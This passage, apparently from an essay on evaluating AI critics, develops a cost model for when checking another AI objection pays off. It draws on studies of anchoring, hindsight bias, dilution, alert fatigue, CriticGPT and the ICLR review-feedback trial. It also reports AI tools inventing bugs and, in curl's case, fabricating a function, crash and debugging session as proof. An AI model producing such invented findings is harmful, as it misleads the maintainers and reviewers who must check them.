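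Friction can fail if people avoid it. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that people who don't much enjoy thinking hard rarely asked for AI help when it was available only on request. People who do enjoy it asked more than twice as often. This is a reason to adapt the support to the person.

For each decision, the researchers' system chose among four kinds of help: none, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on request. It chose based on how certain the AI was, how much the person seemed to know and how much they enjoyed thinking. The researchers trained it on the decisions of 142 people using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to the highest reward. According to Harvard SEAS, participants read about fictitious patients and prescribed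 suitable exercise. The work appeared in a journal in 2026.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version trained to maximise accuracy led to more accurate decisions than any other kind of support. The version trained to help people learn was less successful, and beat the accuracy version only in the first experiment, among people who get less enjoyment from thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that designers still have too few kinds of help that teach people anything.

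The experiments are partly relevant to AI critics because an explanation without a recommendation is close to a consideration. A similar system could learn when to object and when to stay silent. But training it would require a reward, and a question such as whether to accept utilitarianism has no answer key on which to base one. Rewarding the system for users' approval instead would favour a critic that people find pleasant.

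### How to test for anchoring

To detect anchoring, an evaluator can give everyone the same considerations and vary the order. Suppose four facts bear on the bridge's opening date. Half the forecasters read about the late steel first and the builder's good record last, and the other half read the facts in reverse. Both groups have the same information, so their average forecasts should match. If those who began with the steel say 50% and the others say 70%, the order has moved the forecasts by 20 points.

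The evaluator should tell participants that the order is random. Otherwise they might reasonably assume that the AI put its most important point first, and giving that point more weight would not be a mistake. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack recommend a similar precaution with numerical anchors. The evaluator should also check that participants read all four points, because someone who stops after the first has less information than someone who reads them all.

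The spread of final views helps to distinguish anchoring from sensible agreement. Good evidence should bring people closer together, so a narrower spread than in a group without AI is not a bad sign in itself. It suggests anchoring if groups shown the same considerations in different orders settle on different views. In the example, suppose forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of 8 points, compared with 20 among people without AI. People within each group largely agree, but the two groups are far apart. The variance within each group is 8² = 64 and the variance between the two averages is 10² = 100, so order accounts for 100/164, or 61%, of the remaining disagreement.

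Real effects will probably be smaller. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

To measure the effect of what the AI leaves out, the evaluator can give different groups different sets of valid considerations, perhaps from separate runs of the same AI, and compare their final forecasts. Changing the order can't reveal this effect, because every group sees the same selection. The evaluator can also ask people to explain their forecasts. If those who read about the steel first write mostly about suppliers, the AI has influenced which issues seem relevant, even if the average forecast hasn't changed.

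To test whether the AI has replaced people's own search, an evaluator can ask people who saw the AI's list to name considerations it missed, and compare the number of valid ones with the number that people without AI produce. The comparison should leave out points on the AI's list for both groups, or people without AI will get credit for points the other group can't count. A third group that writes its own list before seeing the AI's would show whether doing so helps people keep searching for themselves.

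## How many objections are too many?

An AI critic can write another objection in seconds, but someone then has to check it. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the software developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scanned a program of 1.8 million lines for $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, engineers would need 1,780 hours, or $128,000 of labour, to review them before fixing anything. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check. Contrast may have picked a striking case, but any AI critic creates some imbalance between the effort of producing objections and the effort of checking them.

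### When one more objection pays

Suppose a planner can read one more objection to her plan. The objection is valid with probability *q*, which is the critic's precision. If it is valid, she recognises this with probability *r* and gains *v* by acting on it. If it is false, she accepts it anyway with probability *a* and loses *d*. Either way, she spends *t* checking it. Reading the objection pays if

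*q*·*r*·*v* > (1 − *q*)·*a*·*d* + *t*

Say that a valid objection saves her 60 minutes of later work (*v* = 60) and that she recognises 80% of valid objections. Acting on a false one wastes 30 minutes (*d* = 30), and she accepts 10% of false ones. Checking each objection takes five minutes. The condition becomes 48*q* > 3(1 − *q*) + 5, so an objection is worth checking if *q* is above 8/51, or about 16%. At these values, she should keep reading even if five objections in six are wrong.

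The threshold depends heavily on the stakes, and would fall to 1.7% if a valid objection saved ten hours instead of one. A long list of mostly wrong objections can be worth reading before opening a bridge but not before sending a memo. Even a true objection has to save her more than about six minutes to be worth five minutes of checking, because when *q* is 1, the condition is *r*·*v* > *t*.

The formula also treats every wrong objection as a loss, although the false claim about the bridge contract led the forecaster to the missing load test. To allow for such cases, let *h* be the chance that checking a wrong objection turns up something useful, and *w* the value of what it turns up. The threshold is then

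*q* > (*a*·*d* + *t* − *h*·*w*) / (*r*·*v* + *a*·*d* − *h*·*w*)

If one wrong objection in 20 leads to a discovery worth an hour, *h*·*w* is 3 minutes and the threshold falls from 16% to 10%. If *h*·*w* reached 8 minutes, even an objection that was certain to be wrong would be worth the planner's time. Nobody seems to have measured *h*·*w*, which should include only discoveries the planner wouldn't have made by spending the same five minutes rereading the contract unprompted.

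### Where a ranked list should stop

A critic that can rank its objections by quality should put the best first. Precision then falls down the list, and the planner should stop where it drops below her threshold. The precisions below are invented, and the gains come from the formula with the original values.

| Rank | Precision | Gain from this objection (minutes) | Total gain so far (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
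| 1 | 60% | 23 | 23 |
| 2 | 40% | 12 | 35 |
| 3 | 25% | 5 | 40 |
| 4 | 18% | 1 | 41 |
| 5 | 12% | −2 | 39 |
| 6 | 8% | −4 | 35 |

She does best by reading four. The average precision of all six is 27%, well above the threshold, so an evaluator who reported only the average would miss that reading the last two leaves her worse off. Six more objections at 5% precision would eliminate nearly all the remaining gain. If the critic ranks its objections no better than chance, precision is the same at every rank and the list has no natural stopping point.

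The formula also compares the two bridge critics more fairly than *F*₁, which doesn't count anyone's time. One critic raised three points, one of them valid, and the other raised twenty, five of them valid. At five minutes per check, the long list is worth 95 minutes and the short one 27, so the long list is still better. At ten minutes per check, the time the forecaster spent on the railings, the short list is worth 12 minutes and the long one has a net loss of 5.

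### When people have to find the objections themselves

People who try to think of many objections to their own view can end up more convinced of it. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once one knows an outcome, that it was likely all along. The usual advice for countering it is to think of ways the event could have turned out differently. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. The researchers then asked them for either 2 or 10 ways the other side could have won.

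| Average probability given to the outcome | First experiment (56 students) | Second experiment (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome not revealed | 45% | 48% |
| Outcome revealed, no list | not tested | 58% |
| Outcome revealed, 2 alternatives requested | 55% | 54% |
| Outcome revealed, 10 alternatives requested | 76% | 68% |

Students asked for ten alternatives listed more than the other groups, averaging about seven in the first experiment and nine in the second, yet they also thought the actual outcome was more inevitable. Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. Students rated the difficulty of listing ten alternatives at 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for listing two, and may have inferred from the difficulty that few alternatives existed. Listing two didn't worsen the bias, but it didn't significantly reduce it compared with listing none.

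Two related papers support this explanation. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes rated the known outcome as more likely, which suggests that a feeling of effort can be enough to increase the bias. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports that asking people for 12 alternatives to the result of a football game or the 2000 US presidential election increased the bias, except among those who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

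When an AI supplies ten objections, the user hasn't struggled to produce them, so she has no reason to infer that objections are scarce. She might make the opposite mistake and take their number as a sign that the plan is weak, even though the AI could have listed ten objections to almost any plan. But if the last few are obviously strained, she might reasonably conclude that the AI had run out of good ones. The hindsight experiments can't show which of these happens, because the participants always produced the alternatives themselves.

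The original danger remains for an AI that asks its users to think of objections, so it should probably ask for two rather than ten, or tell them that most people find it hard to think of ten. Researchers could test both designs by randomly assigning people to produce or read either two or ten objections and measuring their confidence in the plan.

### Weak objections beside strong ones

A spurious concern can also weaken the valid objections around it. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. *The Dilution Effect* (Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, 1981) found that people made less extreme predictions about a person when they read irrelevant facts alongside relevant ones. Someone who hears only about the missing load test might lower her bridge forecast to 50%. If she also hears about the railings and the ribbon for the opening ceremony, she might lower it only to 60%, although neither remark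 makes the load test less important.

Alert fatigue is a related problem, best known from hospitals. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, overdoses and drug interactions, and doctors who see too many unhelpful warnings start dismissing them by habit. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

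A high override rate isn't necessarily bad, because many alerts don't apply to the patient. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about half of the alerts. The researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate. The override rate alone therefore can't show whether clinicians are carefully filtering out bad alerts or have stopped reading them.

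Both effects mean that an objection can do harm beyond the time it takes to check. Suppose each extra objection makes the planner slightly less attentive, so that she recognises three other valid objections 75% of the time instead of 80%. She then loses another 0.05 × 60 × 3 = 9 minutes, and the threshold for adding the objection rises from 16% to 33%. A critic's developer can't detect this loss by grading objections one at a time.

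### Real bugs and invented ones

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early AI critic from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, then rated critiques on whether they caught the inserted bug and whether they included invented bugs or nitpicks. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to contain invented problems.

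The researchers could adjust the length of the critiques without retraining the model. The system generated 28 critiques of each piece of code, scored each one by adding its predicted quality to a bonus for every passage it criticised, and chose the critique with the highest score. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which missed fewer bugs but invented more. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would help people most. Choosing one would require the quantities in the cost model, including how long contractors took to check a comment and how often they accepted a false one.

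"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" tested human-AI teams by giving contractors a review that already contained CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often deleted comments but added them less often. The teams' reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of contractors working alone. The contractors seem to have contributed mainly by filtering the AI's comments rather than adding to them.

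CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. People who reviewed such answers alongside CriticGPT's critiques substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters who had no critique. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because only the 24% figure is limited to answers CriticGPT had criticised, and because a persuasive critique could lead a rater to mark down a good answer.

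### Filtering before anyone reads

The organisers of ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, tested a system that removed weak criticism before people saw it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 44,831 reviews of submitted papers. The system commented on the reviews rather than the papers. It asked reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed them to parts of the paper they might have missed, and flagged unprofessional remarks.

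Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 each drafted comments on a review, and a third merged them. A fourth checked the comments for accuracy and deleted any that were superficial or nitpicky, because the researchers didn't want to overwhelm reviewers. A fifth formatted what remained. The comments then had to pass four automated tests, which included checking whether they were constructive and whether they did more than repeat the reviewer. The system withheld its comments on 829 reviews because the comments failed these tests twice, and it judged that another 2,692 reviews needed none. The other 18,946 selected reviews received three or four comments on average, at a cost of about 50 cents per review.

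Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. In one case, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on the Llama model. The system pointed out that the paper seemed to report this for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. When two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, they preferred the revision 89% of the time. But those 100 came from reviews whose writers had used most of the feedback, so the figure doesn't describe the average review.

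Even with all this filtering, reviewers used fewer than one in five comments. Those who revised their reviews used about two-thirds of the comments they received, and a larger share when they received fewer. This resembles alert fatigue, but Thakkar and colleagues did not randomly vary the number of comments, so the pattern doesn't establish it. Longer lists probably went to worse reviews, whose writers may have been less willing to revise. Reviewers can also use a smaller share of comments while making more changes. Someone who uses four of ten comments uses a smaller share than someone who uses two of three, but makes twice as many changes.

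To avoid invented errors, the researchers required the system to be certain and to quote the paper whenever it said a reviewer had misunderstood something. As a result, it pointed out few misunderstandings, and most of its comments just asked for more detail. Pointing out a misunderstanding is probably more valuable than asking for detail, so a strict filter for precision can remove some of the objections with the highest *v*.

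### How many false suggestions get through

The 10% value of *a* in the first example may be optimistic. In *Think Before You Accept*, 65 students decided whether to accept each of eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. They accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones. One flawed suggestion in each set recommended a made-up or misapplied theory, with fictitious references. Nearly a third of the students accepted all eight, typically in under a minute, although they saw an on-screen warning that AI can make mistakes.

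Another 64 students had to write a reason for each decision. They accepted only 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, so the requirement improved their judgment and didn't just make them reject more. With these figures and everything else unchanged, the threshold in the cost model is 36% without reasons and 27% with them. Even among students who didn't accept everything, writing reasons added only about 22 seconds per suggestion, which barely changes the result.

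Half the suggestions were deliberately flawed, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, though the extra time may have helped as much as the reasons did. Some students also rejected flawed suggestions for poor reasons. Of the 24 who rejected the dubious theory because it contradicted or didn't fit their argument, 18 gave no other reason and never noticed that it was false or misrepresented. They might have accepted an equally false theory that supported their argument. The same could happen with any wrong objection that sounds right, such as the one about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.

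### The reports sent to curl

Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program installed in billions of phones, cars and other devices. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw in it. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) writes that assessing a report takes between a few hours and several days, usually for several people. That makes *t* far larger than in the planner's example, but *v* can also be enormous because so many devices run curl.

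At first, the project received many AI-generated reports of problems that didn't exist. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop", and by early July only about 5% of all reports had identified a genuine vulnerability. In a typical example from Stenberg's talk, the AI had invented the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session that supposedly proved it. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026.

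The quality of the reports then rose sharply. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, even though every recent report involved AI. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of his posts, puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at about 15% to 16%.

But the number of reports rose too. The project averaged about two a week in the first half of 2025. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, as *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) recounts, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. With two reports a week and 5% precision, the maintainers had to deal with about two a week that weren't vulnerabilities, compared with about six when they received seven a week at 15%. Precision had tripled, but so had the time they spent on these reports, if each took equally long. In October, about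 ten reports a day arrived for several days, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* describes.

How many objections are too many also depends on what counts as a valid one. In November 2026, curl's maintainers finished assessing 45 vulnerabilities claimed by OSS Scanner, a service run by Anthropic. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports the results.

| Verdict | Number of claims |
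|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The service's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 91% if any real problem does. Stenberg says the reports are high in quality but far too readily describe bugs as vulnerabilities. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about which minor flaws count as vulnerabilities, which lowered the 11% figure. The completely wrong report shows how large *d* can be, since its proposed fix would have replaced correct code and created the vulnerability the report described.

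Most of the bugs were real but had never troubled a user. Here *q* is high and *v* is small, so even true objections may not be worth the time spent on them. Stenberg is considering whether to stay in the programme if its findings remain this trivial.

The maintainers have tried to reduce the burden. curl's disclosure policy asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words rather than paste long AI-written explanations, which should reduce *t*. Since late October, reporters have had to submit less serious flaws publicly so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg attributes this change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). The project also limits each contributor to two open proposed code changes, which encourages them to send their best ones first.

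The project's experience with the security company Aisle was much better. Over about a year, Aisle's engineers used AI tools to find flaws that led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, attributes this success to detailed and accurate findings backed by skilled people. As with CriticGPT, people helped filter the AI's output, but here they did so before the maintainers saw it. Filtering moves some of the checking to other people but does not remove it. It still makes sense when those people are faster or more numerous than the ones who would otherwise have to check.

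### What an evaluation should report

An evaluator who wants to know how many objections an AI critic should show needs to measure at least four things.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Precision by rank | Experts grade the first objection on every list, then the second, and so on |
| Checking time | Record how long people spend on each objection, including those they dismiss |
| False objections accepted | Count the wrong objections that people act on, as a share of all the wrong ones they see |
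| Valid objections ignored | Count the valid objections that people dismiss or never read, as a share of all the valid ones they see |

An evaluator needs roughly 200 lists to estimate a precision of about 16% at a given rank to within 5 percentage points. The evaluator should also say what counted as valid, since OSS Scanner's precision could have been 11% or 91% depending on the definition.

Evaluators should report valid objections that people never read separately from those they read and rejected. If people stop reading halfway, the list is probably too long. If they read a valid objection and reject it, the critic may need to explain it better or offer evidence they can check. Evaluators who measure this with prepared objections should keep the share of wrong ones realistic.

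These measures capture neither dilution nor the chance that a long list anchors people on the AI's concerns and stops them looking for their own. The evaluator can test for both by randomly assigning people to see the first three, six or twelve objections from the same ranked list, then comparing the quality of their final judgements and the total time they took. If people who saw six objections judge no better than those who saw three, the last three objections only took up their time.
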